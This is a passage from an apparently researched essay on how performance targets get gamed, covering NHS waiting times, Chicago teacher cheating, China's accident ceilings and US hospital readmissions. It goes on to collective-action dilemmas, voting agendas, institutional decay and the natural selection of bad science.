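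In the worst example that Bevan and Hood give, a large hospital met its target for new eye appointments without falsifying any figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that is probably an underestimate. The case fits the multitask model almost exactly, because the same doctors, working the same hours, spent less time on unmeasured patients and more on measured ones.

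Bevan and Hood found gaming in 7% to 33% of organisations, depending on the inquiry, and concluded that nobody could know how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) could estimate the net effect by comparing England with Scotland, which shared a health policy until the UK government devolved it in 1999. England then cut the maximum wait for planned hospital treatment in steps, from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months by the end of 2005. Scotland kept its general guarantee of 12 months for most of this period, without publishing hospitals' results or threatening their managers.

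Propper and colleagues compared how waits changed in England and Scotland between 1997–99 and 2000–04. The targets shortened the average wait by 13 days. For the patient at the 90th percentile, who waits longer than nine in ten others, they shortened it by 55 days. Patients who would have waited least waited about one day longer. Much of this difference arises because long waits grew in Scotland, so the estimate assumes that they would have grown in England too without the targets. Similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland, which also did without the regime, make that plausible. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, their companion study of the waiting lists themselves, found that the proportion of long waits fell relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the effect differed.

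Propper and colleagues then looked for the costs that the multitask model predicts. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, and hospitals added 8% more people to the lists, so they did not meet the targets by turning patients away. Emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays did not change. Some hospitals manipulated their lists by suspending or removing patients. But the researchers found no sign that hospitals reordered patients to beat the deadline and no fall in the quality of care, and some outcomes improved. They suggest that a prominent target may work like a mission when almost everyone agrees that something needs to improve.

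The two accounts are compatible. The national comparison measured quality mostly by death rates, so it would miss harm like that done to the eye patients, who went blind but did not die. A list of scandals would leave out hundreds of thousands of slightly shorter waits. I think the comparison deserves more weight in judging whether the policy did good overall, because it includes ordinary patients as well as those who came to an inspector's attention. It doesn't show how much harm occurred where no one was measuring.

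Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied the four-hour target for emergency departments and found that many patients left just before the limit. They used the shape of this spike in departures to estimate what would have happened without the target. Affected patients waited about 20 minutes less. Doctors also treated them more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, which was expensive and not an intended effect of the target. Yet mortality among these patients fell by about 14%, and the evidence suggested that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, were responsible.

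Bevan and Hood listed a peak in departures at four hours among the signs of gaming. The peak could come from clerks changing the times on forms or from doctors hurrying to see patients who have already waited three and a half hours. It is a good reason to investigate, but we cannot tell from the peak alone whether patients were worse off.

These outcomes are hard to describe as ones no participant wanted. Patients with long waits gained, ministers could point to success, and most managers kept their jobs. Ambulance services allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns to meet their target, which would have given townspeople faster ambulances and rural residents slower ones. The case of the eye patients who lost their sight comes closest, since presumably no manager or newly referred patient would have chosen those injuries in exchange for earlier appointments. But the earlier appointments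 did benefit the new patients. Everyone would have preferred prompt care for both groups, but the hospital may not have had the money or doctors to provide it.

### Altered answers, pass marks and accident ceilings

In 1996, Chicago began putting public schools with low test results on probation and making some pupils repeat a year if they scored too low. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched the test records for teachers who had altered their pupils' answers. They looked for classes that had both a jump in scores one year followed by a drop the next, and an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving an identical run of answers to hard questions. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of primary school classes each year, and that even fairly small changes in incentives made it more common.

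The school system then let them check their method by retesting classes under controlled conditions. *Catching Cheating Teachers*, also published in 2003, reports that scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, whereas classes with large gains but no suspicious answers mostly kept their gains. So the method could tell cheating from good teaching, and most of the classes with large gains had not got them by cheating.

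Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied a distortion that requires no cheating. When a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, raising a pupil from just below the pass mark to just above it improves the rating, but helping a very weak pupil who still fails does not. They compared Chicago pupils tested after new accountability rules came in with pupils tested earlier who had had similar scores two years before their tests. Pupils in the middle of the range gained, the weakest fifth or so gained little or nothing, and the results for the strongest were mixed.

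The target worked for the pupils in the middle, who learned more of what the tests covered. The weakest pupils, whom the reform claimed to protect, have good reason to reject the result. Unlike the altered answers, this problem comes directly from the formula. A measure that gave credit for every pupil's progress would remove the special reward at the pass mark, though it would still miss whatever the tests don't cover.

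China's accident targets had a real aim, but they gave officials an even stronger reason to adjust the figures. From 2004 the government set each province annual ceilings for deaths from several kinds of accident, and exceeding one could block officials' promotions. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that many provinces reported deaths just below a ceiling and very few just above it. Nobody can control fatal accidents that precisely, so the natural explanation is that officials manipulated the numbers.

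Reported deaths also fell more in provinces that extended the safety incentives to city officials. Some of this fall may be real, because local officials can close a dangerous mine or enforce traffic rules. But they can also hide deaths, and most of the deaths Fisman and Wang could count were reported by officials. In England, Propper and colleagues could compare waiting lists with hospital records and deaths. Without an equally independent count of accidents, a larger fall in reported deaths is weak evidence of greater safety. Officials who got promoted benefited from the false figures in any case, and so did their superiors, who could claim the policy was working.

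### The dispute over hospital readmissions

If its critics are right, the American Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program is a better example of a target producing an outcome nobody wanted. Congress created it in 2010. Since October 2012, Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has cut payments to hospitals if too many of their patients return within 30 days. The programme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Its premise was that good care and careful discharge prevent patients from coming back. But a hospital can also reduce readmissions by not admitting sick patients who return, and a patient who dies at home does not count as a readmission.

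Readmissions fell under the programme. Wadhera and colleagues (2018), writing in *JAMA*, used data on about eight million hospital stays to compare deaths within 30 days of discharge before and after it began. Deaths rose more than earlier trends would have predicted among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. The increase was concentrated among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed.

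Khera and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Network Open*, studied the same three conditions over much the same period and disagreed. Deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising before Congress passed the law, and they saw no change of direction when the programme was announced or when the penalties began. Meanwhile, deaths in hospital were falling. If hospitals save or discharge more very ill patients who would once have died on the ward, some of them will die at home instead, so deaths after discharge can rise without care getting worse.

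The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened without the programme. The penalties applied to most general hospitals from the same date, and the hospitals that Congress exempted, many of them small and rural, are a less natural comparison than Scotland was for England. Both studies relied on earlier trends instead, and modest differences in how the trend is drawn can determine whether a small rise in mortality looks like an effect. I don't think these studies establish that the penalty killed people, but they don't rule it out either. The pattern that Wadhera and colleagues found among patients who were not readmitted is worrying enough to need an explanation.

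If the harm was real, hardly anyone would have wanted it. Medicare saved money and some hospitals avoided penalties, but neither would knowingly have accepted additional deaths in return. A teacher who alters answers, by contrast, gets the result she wanted. Harm that no participant wants is most likely, and hardest to detect, where each person can believe that the measure is improving for good reasons.

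### What makes a target hold up better

The simplest defence is to check the figures. In 2002 England's Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 NHS organisations and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Earlier, the National Audit Office had found that nine organisations improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of these cases came to light only because of outside pressure. Chicago's retests show that an audit can also clear honest people, which matters if good teachers are to accept it. There is strong evidence that audits detect gaming, but the evidence that they deter it is weaker because the English checks were irregular and came after the event.

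Auditing also requires someone who wants to know whether the figures are accurate. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers preferred not to look too closely, because they benefited from reported improvements as much as managers did. They recommend an independent body for performance data and more in-person inspections. Inspectors who visited hospitals and ambulance services found much of the gaming that the figures had concealed, and staff often tell visiting inspectors things they would not put in a written report.

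Additional measures help if they capture what the first leaves out. In the angle picture, one test that responds only to drill and another that responds only to deeper teaching can together remove the distortion. But if the second test is very noisy, a cautious employer will give it little weight, and much of the distortion returns. Having many measures is not enough. The star ratings drew on about 50 kinds of targets, yet one study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

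*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* shows how a firm can use discretionary bonuses, based on human judgement, to correct for some of what its figures miss. Courts cannot enforce the promise of such a bonus, so workers must trust the firm to keep it. If the figures are nearly perfect, the firm loses little by breaking the promise and relying on the figures alone, so the promise is no longer credible. In other cases, figures and judgement can reinforce each other. These are theoretical results, and a public service would also have to guard against favouritism.

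Holmstrom and Milgrom would instead divide the job, so that one person does the measurable work and another does the rest. A bonus for the measurable work then no longer draws effort away from the other work. They cite research on electronics firms, in which difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff rather than use independent agents. That fits their theory, but it is evidence about how firms organise themselves and doesn't show that reorganising a school or hospital would improve results. Some tasks also can't be separated, such as first and follow-up eye appointments, where the same doctor should usually see the patient both times.

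Another approach is to keep people uncertain about what will count. Bevan and Hood propose publishing the rules for assessing hospitals in advance but revealing some details only afterwards, much as drivers may know where speed cameras are without knowing which are switched on. Manheim also suggests keeping measures secret or choosing them after the event, but warns that people may find hidden rules unfair and stop trusting those who set them. In theory, uncertainty reduces gaming but exposes the people being assessed to more risk, and they may want higher pay to accept it. Neither paper reports a trial of its proposals in a public service.

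Manheim's easiest suggestion is to work out how people could game a measure before adopting it. A teacher who notices that good students ask questions, and plans to give marks for asking them, can probably foresee that students will ask pointless ones. A ministry could likewise have asked staff at an eye clinic what they would do if only first appointments had a target. The exercise takes an afternoon, though it would not catch every problem.

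The last option is to attach fewer consequences to the measure. Bevan and Hood use the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, to illustrate why this works. A statistical analysis of deaths, applied to old records, would have identified him in 1988. If Shipman had known about such a system and its thresholds, he would probably have kept his killings below them. The old records were informative because he did not know anyone would use them this way.

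But low stakes also remove the reason to improve. Ambulance services missed their eight-minute target for years while little depended on it, and Scotland's gentler regime did not shorten waits. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018) directly tested what happens when targets are retired. The NHS had paid English family doctors for meeting a long list of care standards, and in 2014 it stopped paying for some of them. Recorded performance on those standards fell immediately, while it changed little on standards that still earned money. Part of the fall may be doctors recording less rather than doing less, especially for things like lifestyle advice, where the record may be the only evidence that it was given. An institution that retires a target therefore needs another way to find out whether the work continues,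 and it is best to start collecting that second measure before anyone has a reason to influence it.

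## How separate rational choices add up to a result everyone rejects

A ministry can withdraw a target that does harm, but universities cannot withdraw a league table that somebody else runs. Each university may recognise that the table does not measure good teaching and still do best by trying to rise in it.

### Ten universities and a league table

Suppose that ten universities compete in a ranking that counts publications and famous appointments but not teaching. Each can move money from teaching into whatever raises its ranking. Doing so gains it 3, in applicants and donations, and costs each of the ten 0.5, itself included, because they take on one another's graduates as research students and staff. What a university ends up with depends on how many of the others do the same:

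| Others that move money | Result of keeping it in teaching | Result of moving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 6 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 9 | −4.5 | −2 |

Each university does 2.5 better by moving the money, whatever it expects the others to do. All ten therefore move it and end at −2, although they could all have stayed at 0. This can happen without any president being greedy or mistaken, because a president who plans to spend the donations on scholarships faces the same payoffs.

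Game theorists call this a many-player prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither confessed. If *N* participants can each gain *b* from a choice that costs every one of them *c*, the dilemma arises when

*c < b < Nc*.

Separate choices add up to a result everyone rejects when the gain from each choice is larger than the chooser's own share of its cost, so everyone makes it, but smaller than what everyone's choices together cost each chooser, so everyone ends up worse off. In this example, the gain of 3 lies between 0.5 and 5. With a gain of 6, all ten universities would end at +1. The formula assumes that each further move does the same harm, which may not hold in real cases. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, also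 note that there is surprisingly little agreement on what counts as a dilemma among more than two players.

Some of the ten universities can gain by holding back even if the rest do not. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) asks how small such a group can be. If *m* universities keep their money in teaching, each of them ends at −(*N* − *m*)*c*. That beats the result when everyone moves, *b* − *Nc*, only if *m* is greater than *b*/*c*, which is 6 here. Six universities would break even, and seven would come out ahead, at −1.5 each. The three outsiders would end at +1.5 and would drop to 0 if all three joined, so they would want this outcome to continue, although all ten universities rejected the original one. Schelling points out that a coalition can be too large in the sense that it leaves the outsiders no reason to form one of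 their own.

### Who has to lose

The universities have so far been identical. Suppose instead that one of them recruits most of its staff from abroad and loses only 0.2 for each university that moves money. When all ten move, it ends at 3 − 2 = +1, while the others still end at −2. The total is −17, nearly as bad as the −20 of the original case, but one participant wants this outcome because it is better off than if nobody had moved.

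So the condition has to hold for each participant separately. If *b<sub>i</sub>* is what participant *i* gains from its own choice and *c<sub>i</sub>* is what it loses from each participant's choice, then *b<sub>i</sub>* must be less than *Nc<sub>i</sub>* for every *i*. In the example, anyone who loses less than 0.3 per move benefits overall. A large total or average loss therefore doesn't show that every participant is worse off. The same condition applies to the claim about disempowerment, because anyone who gains more from replacing people with AI than they lose through everyone else's replacements wants the result.

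If the nine losers compensated the tenth, all ten could again reject the outcome. Each of the nine would gain 2 if everyone held back, so together they could easily pay the tenth more than the 1 it would give up. The economist Ronald Coase described bargains of this kind. Without such a payment, the outcome is very bad for nine of the ten, but the tenth still prefers it.

Whether everyone rejects a result also depends on who is counted. Schelling remarks that an inefficient result is a problem for the people caught in it, who may be racketeers trying to enforce silence or firms trying to form a monopoly. Firms that fail to keep prices high are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would prefer that all of them charged more, but their customers would not.

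### Majority votes that end at a rejected option

A group can also reach a unanimously worse outcome by voting on it. Three committee members rank four options as follows:

| Member | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | x | y | b | a |
| Ben | a | x | y | b |
| Cara | b | a | x | y |

The committee first compares x with a, and Ben and Cara vote for a. It then compares a with b, and Ann and Cara vote for b. Finally, it compares b with y, and Ann and Ben vote for y. The committee has chosen y, although all three members prefer x to y. Everyone voted honestly, and each decision had a two-thirds majority.

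*Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013) uses the same example with different labels and works out when a series of majority votes can end in an option that everyone ranks below the starting one. Nobody in the example was in the majority all three times, because anyone who was would have to prefer the final option to the starting one. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two votes could not have produced this result. The reversal therefore needs at least four options. With four or more, it is a common possibility, and it can also arise when committees select members or divide a budget between claimants through a series of majority votes.

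Thinking ahead can help. Cara prefers b to a, but if she foresees that b will lose to y in the last vote, she will vote for a, which would beat y. The committee then chooses a, and no other option is better for all three members. Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, reports that when votes eliminate options one by one, members who think ahead never choose an option that is worse for everyone than another. Under other procedures, they can. Suppose the committee first votes on whether to adopt y. If it rejects y, it votes on whether to adopt b, and if it rejects b too, it chooses between a and x. Everyone knows that a would beat x and that b would beat a, so rejecting y means getting b. Ann and Ben prefer y to b, so the committee adopts y in the first vote.

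The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that, at least in theory, these cases are not contrived. Suppose the options are points on a plane, such as budgets with one sum for schools and another for hospitals, and each voter prefers budgets closer to her own ideal. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that a series of majority votes can lead from any budget to any other unless some budget beats every other, which is very rare. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences and noted that a suitable agenda can lead even to "Pareto dominated points", options for which some alternative is better for at least one voter and worse for none. Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem is about a different question,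 whether any rule can combine people's rankings consistently.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* why the agenda setter's power is smaller in practice. The agenda setter must know all the voters' preferences, and the voters must vote honestly at every step, even between options they can hardly tell apart. Moving away from the centre of opinion may also take an impractically long agenda, with proposals that swing wildly from side to side. Feld and colleagues measure this difficulty with the yolk, their name for the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' ideal points in half. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is to move outwards. British and American parliamentary procedure adds a further safeguard by normally putting existing policy into the last vote. If x is the existing policy, y wins the earlier votes and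 then loses to x three to none.

A committee member who controlled such an agenda would never steer towards y, because she too prefers x, and an outsider who did so would presumably want y. For nobody to want the outcome, the agenda has to be an accident, as when a legislature settles one question a year and never returns to the earlier ones. Even then, a single motion to compare y with x would pass unanimously, a simple remedy that the ten universities lack.

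### When nobody wants to go first

Universities could also be stuck in a bad situation that none of them would return to once they had all left it. Suppose the ten universities consider withdrawing from the ranking. A university that withdraws alone loses 4, because applicants assume it has something to hide. Its payoff rises by 1 for each other university that withdraws. Staying in yields 0 whatever the others do. Staying is therefore best if nobody else leaves, but if all the others leave, leaving yields 5. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both equilibria, and every university prefers the one in which everyone leaves.

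This is a coordination trap. If six universities left together, each would gain 1, and every further university would gain by following. Once all ten had left, four could go back and the other six would still prefer to stay out. *Beyond Dominance and Nash* judges an equilibrium's stability by how many defectors it can withstand, and traces the question of stability to the philosophers Jean-Jacques Rousseau and David Hume. In Rousseau's example, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if each keeps to his post.

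A coordination trap looks much like a prisoner's dilemma while it lasts, since everyone complains and nobody acts. The two differ once the participants agree to change. Universities that have left the ranking together have no reason to rejoin it, but universities that have promised to protect teaching can still gain 2.5 each by breaking the promise. Schelling treats this as the main division among such problems. In some, the better set of choices is self-enforcing once people expect it, while in others it needs coercion, an enforceable contract or a way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's.

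His hockey players could be in either situation. In 1969 *Newsweek* quoted a player who thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He expected that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. If players go without helmets only because they fear ridicule, one season of everyone wearing them will end the problem. But many also believed that a helmet made them play worse. If that is true, each player would be tempted to take his off again, and the league would have to keep enforcing the rule.

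A common date, or a public pledge such as "we leave if at least five others do", may be enough to escape a coordination trap. The pledge fails if the universities cannot see who has kept it, or if the loss from leaving without enough others is so large that none will risk it. Three universities that left and found no followers would lose 2 each. A pledge is much too weak for the dilemma, because each university that signs does better by breaking its pledge while the others keep theirs.

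### Group size, pastures and field evidence

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, and that large groups are worse at doing so than small ones. In a large group, each member receives only a small share of the benefit of her own contribution. Large groups therefore need coercion, or some benefit that only contributors receive, such as the insurance a trade union offers its members. In a small group, one member may have so much at stake that she will provide the shared benefit by herself, and the others may then leave it to her.

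The university example supports only part of this. If one move does a total harm of 5, spread equally over *N* universities, the mover's net gain is 3 − 5/*N*. That is 0.5 with two universities, 2.5 with ten and 2.95 with a hundred, so the incentive at ten is already close to its limit of 3. If larger groups fail more often, the more likely reason is that cheating is harder to detect and agreement is harder to reach. Unequal stakes can help, because a university that bore more than 3 of the 5 itself would hold back voluntarily.

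Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture open to all. Each herdsman keeps the whole value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin was mainly concerned with population growth, and his remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He later conceded that he should have written about an *unmanaged* commons. Even without rules, the herdsmen may be in a situation other than a prisoner's dilemma. FAO's *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property* considers others, including the coordination game and the game of chicken. In chicken, each person would like to leave a task to others but would rather do it than see it left undone. For example, a farmer downstream may repair the shared canal himself if the alternative is no water.

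In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied people who had managed shared resources for generations. The villagers of Törbel in Switzerland had a rule from 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the common alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke it and kept half of the fines. The arrangement was neither private ownership nor control by a distant state, the only two options many readers of Hardin had thought possible.

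Ostrom drew eight principles from such cases. The boundaries of the resource and the group are clear, the rules suit local conditions, and the people bound by the rules can help change them. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, and disputes can be settled quickly and cheaply. The state lets the group organise itself, and large systems are built from smaller ones. Ostrom also described failures, including fisheries in Turkey that lacked most of these features. She derived the principles from the same kind of cases that she used to support them, and many of the successes were arrangements that had already survived for centuries, so the cases are better evidence that self-government can work than of how often it will. They still refute the claim that people in Hardin's situation are bound to ruin what they share.

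The ten universities would find Törbel hard to copy. Villagers know how many cows a neighbour fed last winter, but a university can relabel its spending. The group also has no clear boundary, since any university in the world can enter the ranking. Coercion leaves the same gap if it stops at a national border. With the figures used here, a law that bound seven universities would still leave them better off, however many stayed outside it, because each act of restraint always saves them the same amount. Schelling's whalers are in a worse position, because if enough other vessels hunt without limit, no group of restrained whalers, however large, would benefit from its restraint.

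### Playing the same game every year

Universities meet in the same ranking every year, and repetition can make restraint locally rational without any law. Suppose that all ten keep their money in teaching, on the understanding that if one breaks ranks, everyone will move money from the next year on. Breaking ranks gains a university 2.5 once and then costs it 2 every year. Let *δ* be the weight it gives to next year relative to this one. Restraint is the better choice if

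2.5 ≤ 2*δ* / (1 − *δ*),

which means that *δ* must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. In general it must be at least (*b* − *c*) / ((*N* − 1)*c*). The threat is credible, because once everyone else moves their money, moving one's own is the best reply.

This threshold is easy to meet if breaches come to light at once. If a university can shift money for three years before anyone notices, *δ* has to be at least 0.82. A president who cares about results only while she is in office, and who has a one in three chance of leaving each year, cannot give next year a weight above 0.67. She would keep to the understanding if breaches were noticed at once, but break it if they went unnoticed for three years. Restraint also fails if everyone knows when the last ranking will appear. Nobody has anything to lose by a breach in the final year, so the threat of punishment has no force in the year before, or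 in any earlier year. The threat also never deters the university that bears only 0.2 per move, because it would gain 2.8 from the breach and then 1 in every year of the supposed punishment.

Repetition does not ensure restraint either. If everyone expects the others to move money every year, moving it every year is still an equilibrium. The repeated dilemma is then something like a coordination trap, as the title of an online essay, *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, suggests. The essay adds that people may fail to coordinate because they prefer different equilibria. In its example, Alice and Bob want to go to a pub together, but Alice likes one pub twice as much as the other and Bob has the opposite taste. Meeting at either pub would be an equilibrium, but each may hold out for their own favourite to influence later evenings, and they may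 spend tonight apart. Similarly, universities that all want a truce could fail to get one because some want to limit research appointments and others advertising.

### How cooperation decays from within

Every remedy for a dilemma depends on monitors being willing to keep monitoring and most members being willing to comply even when nobody is watching. Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek (2024), in *How institutions decay*, argue that this willingness can fade without a budget cut or other outside shock. In the psychological theory they use, people act for immediate enjoyment, for gain, or because something is right. The last motive is the weakest, and it fades unless it is reinforced, for example by seeing others act on it. In one study they cite, senior civil servants in Indonesia were much less inclined to take a bribe in hypothetical cases if they knew that colleagues or superiors had refused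 one.

Members may stop believing in their organisation's aims. At one marketing company, employees had worked long hours without extra pay because they believed in its values of openness and equality. The chief executive then expanded the firm within three years from 12 employees and 300 projects a year to more than 30 employees and 770 projects. The staff saw this as greed, took later incidents as further hypocrisy, and stopped asking him for explanations. In other cases, people still believe in the aims but become discouraged, like the volunteers who left a centre for victims of sexual assault and domestic violence because they had too little support.

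Rewards can also override a sense of duty. Dutch auditors are supposed to turn away clients whose budgets are too small for a proper audit. When researchers gave them hypothetical cases, auditors at firms that tied promotion to revenue were more willing to accept these risky clients than auditors at firms that promoted by seniority. In *Reputation Traps*, Wittek (2022) argues more generally that the conditions that start cooperation may not sustain it. Incentives, concern for reputation, autonomy and group loyalty can all get people to contribute and later make them less willing to do so.

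Turnover can also weaken a truce. Herzog and colleagues describe a model by the economic historian Avner Greif in which newcomers exploit a system based on trust because they did not help to build it and have no reputation to lose. A new university president could be in the same position. She inherits a truce that her predecessors made, and if she breaks it, she will see what she gained in the first ranking published during her tenure.

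Herzog and colleagues present their cases as illustrations, which cannot show how common this kind of decay is. The marketing company's troubles also began with a decision to expand, so they may not have come from ordinary cooperation wearing out. A Dutch report they cite examined 38 public and semi-public organisations whose leadership had deteriorated. In almost all of them, the checks on the leadership were missing, worked badly or had lost their influence. Such failures were more likely the longer the director had been in office. The report has no comparison group of healthy organisations, but the pattern is plausible because each member would rather leave checking on others to somebody else. Törbel's official had a reason to go on checking because he kept half of every fine. At the Rochdale housing corporation, the director stayed for 19 years and had the organisation buy him a Maserati.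 The board trusted him too much to control him, and the regulator did nothing after a whistleblower reported irregularities.

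## How competition removes institutions that protect what is not measured

The ten universities in the league table all survived, whatever they chose. But a college that keeps losing applicants closes, and a firm that keeps losing customers goes bankrupt. If institutions that protect unmeasured things score worse, they become rarer over time, even if nobody's decisions get worse.

### Drift without a change of course

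Selection requires that institutions differ, that the differences affect which ones survive or spread, and that new institutions resemble the ones they imitate or grew from. Suppose training colleges differ only in how much of their budget they spend on pastoral care, which nobody measures. Some spend 30%, some 20% and some 10%. They spend the rest on exam preparation and score 70, 80 and 90 respectively. Students move towards colleges with higher scores, so each year every group's share of students changes in proportion to its score.

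| Year | Students in 30% colleges | In 20% colleges | In 10% colleges | Average spent on pastoral care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 39% | 38% | 23% | 22% |
| 15 | 8% | 31% | 61% | 15% |
| 30 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 11% |

No college changed its budget in those 30 years. The middle group first gained students from the 30% colleges and then lost students to the 10% colleges. Average spending cannot fall below 10% until some college tries spending less, because selection only spreads budgets that already exist.

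The drift never starts if families can see pastoral care and value it as much as exam results, since all three groups then score 100. A rule that every college must spend at least 20% stops the drift at 20%. Imperfect copying can also stop it. Suppose there are only 30% and 10% colleges, and each year a tenth of the 10% group goes back to spending 30%, perhaps under heads who trained in the older kind of college. The share of students in 30% colleges then settles at

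0.1 × 90 / (90 − 70) = 45%.

If the colleges that spend 30% scored only 50, their share would settle at 22.5%. But copying errors can also lead a head to spend only 5%, and that new, lower level of spending can then spread through selection.

### Research methods under pressure to publish

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath applied this reasoning to research in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). Statisticians have published guidelines against misusing statistics for decades, yet the misuse has persisted. Smaldino and McElreath blame incentives more than ignorance, and their explanation doesn't require anyone to cheat. Methods that produce many publications spread because successful labs train students who start their own labs, and other labs imitate prestigious ones.

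In their simulation, 100 labs test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. A study of a true hypothesis confirms it 80% of the time. A study of a false one sometimes seems to confirm it as well, and careful work makes these false positives rarer but takes longer. For a lab with effort *e*, between 1 and 100, the false-positive rate is

0.8 / (1 + 0.2*e*),

and the chance that it does a new study in a given period is 1 − 0.2 log<sub>10</sub> *e*. Only positive results earn credit. Old labs close, and labs with a lot of credit found new ones, which inherit their methods with small random changes. These formulas imply the following output per lab:

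| Effort | False-positive rate | True findings per 100 periods | False findings per 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 15 | 20% | 6 | 14 |
| 1 | 67% | 8 | 60 |

The labs in the simulation start at an effort of 75, but a lab at minimum effort publishes nearly nine times as much. It also makes more true discoveries, but readers cannot tell its 8 true findings from its 60 false ones. Over time, effort collapses and most published findings are false. Replication, with a heavy penalty for labs whose findings fail, slows the decline but does not stop it.

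*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes how other researchers later rebuilt the simulation without its creators' help. In a correction to the original paper, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged a coding error that made every lab replicate studies at the initial rate, whatever rate it had inherited. A lab's willingness to replicate therefore could not affect its success. They report that their conclusions hold once they fix the error. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* reports that Higginson and Munafò reached a similar result with another model, in which labs do best by pursuing novel findings in small studies that would detect a real effect only 10% to 40% of the time.

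The decline depends on what labs can do to get ahead. In the model in *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020), labs can spend effort on theory, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Labs then returned to high effort in their experiments, and false positives fell to the technical minimum even without replication. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* considers reforms that change what earns credit. Some journals now accept registered reports, which means they review a study's plan and commit to publishing the study before anyone knows the result, so a lab gains nothing from a false positive. Funders could also draw lots among proposals that pass a check on their methods, so that a long list of publications no longer wins the grant.

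The evidence on real research is less dramatic than the simulation. Smaldino and McElreath reviewed about 60 years of data on the statistical power of studies in the behavioural sciences (their chance of detecting a real effect) and found no improvement despite repeated appeals. The appeals failed, but the data don't show a decline, perhaps because methods were already poor when the data begin or because something kept them from getting worse. Some evidence also suggests that reform changes what journals publish. Allen and Mehler found far more negative results among registered reports than in the general literature, although researchers who volunteer for such a format may have been more careful to begin with.

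### When people still care about the goal

One thing that could keep methods from getting worse is that scientists want to find the truth. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, added a motive of this kind to a model of selection, which he intended to cover hospitals, schools and markets as well as laboratories. As in Baker's model of bonuses, the measure and the goal are two directions with an angle *γ* between them. A participant who puts in effort *e* in a direction *θ* away from the measure achieves

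score = *e* cos *θ*, contribution to the goal = *e* cos(*γ* − *θ*).

When *θ* = 0, a participant works only for the score. If *γ* is 45°, 71% of the effort still serves the goal. At 90° none of it does, and above 90° the effort harms the goal.

Participants inherit their direction and choose only their effort. They weigh the burden of effort against two rewards, the satisfaction of serving the goal and their standing relative to the score they need to survive professionally. A shortfall from that score counts 2.25 times as much as an equal surplus. The intensity of competition is the share of participants who fall short. In the main version of the model, each participant who falls short has a 10% chance of being removed per round. Anyone removed is replaced by a newcomer who works in nearly the same direction as a randomly chosen winner.

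After 100 rounds with *γ* at 45°, the average score was highest when about 60% of participants were losing, but the average contribution to the goal stopped rising at about 40%. A ministry that judged the system by its scores would therefore choose too much competition. When 90% were losing, the participants who cared most about the goal in their practice tended to give up, including talented ones.

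Over 10,000 rounds, practices drifted towards the measure at every intensity of competition, but stopped before fully optimising it. Milder competition delayed the drift but barely changed where it stopped. That point depended on how well the measure matched the goal and how much participants cared about the goal.

A simplified version of the model helps explain why the drift stops. People who care about the goal work harder when their work serves it, and part of that extra effort also raises their score. Suppose that standing rises linearly with the score, that participants care equally about a unit of score and a unit of contribution, and that *γ* is 45°. The highest scores then go to those with *θ* at about 11°, a quarter of the way from the measure to the goal. If nobody cares about the goal, selection favours 0°, the direction of the measure alone. However much people care, it never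 favours a direction more than halfway to the goal.

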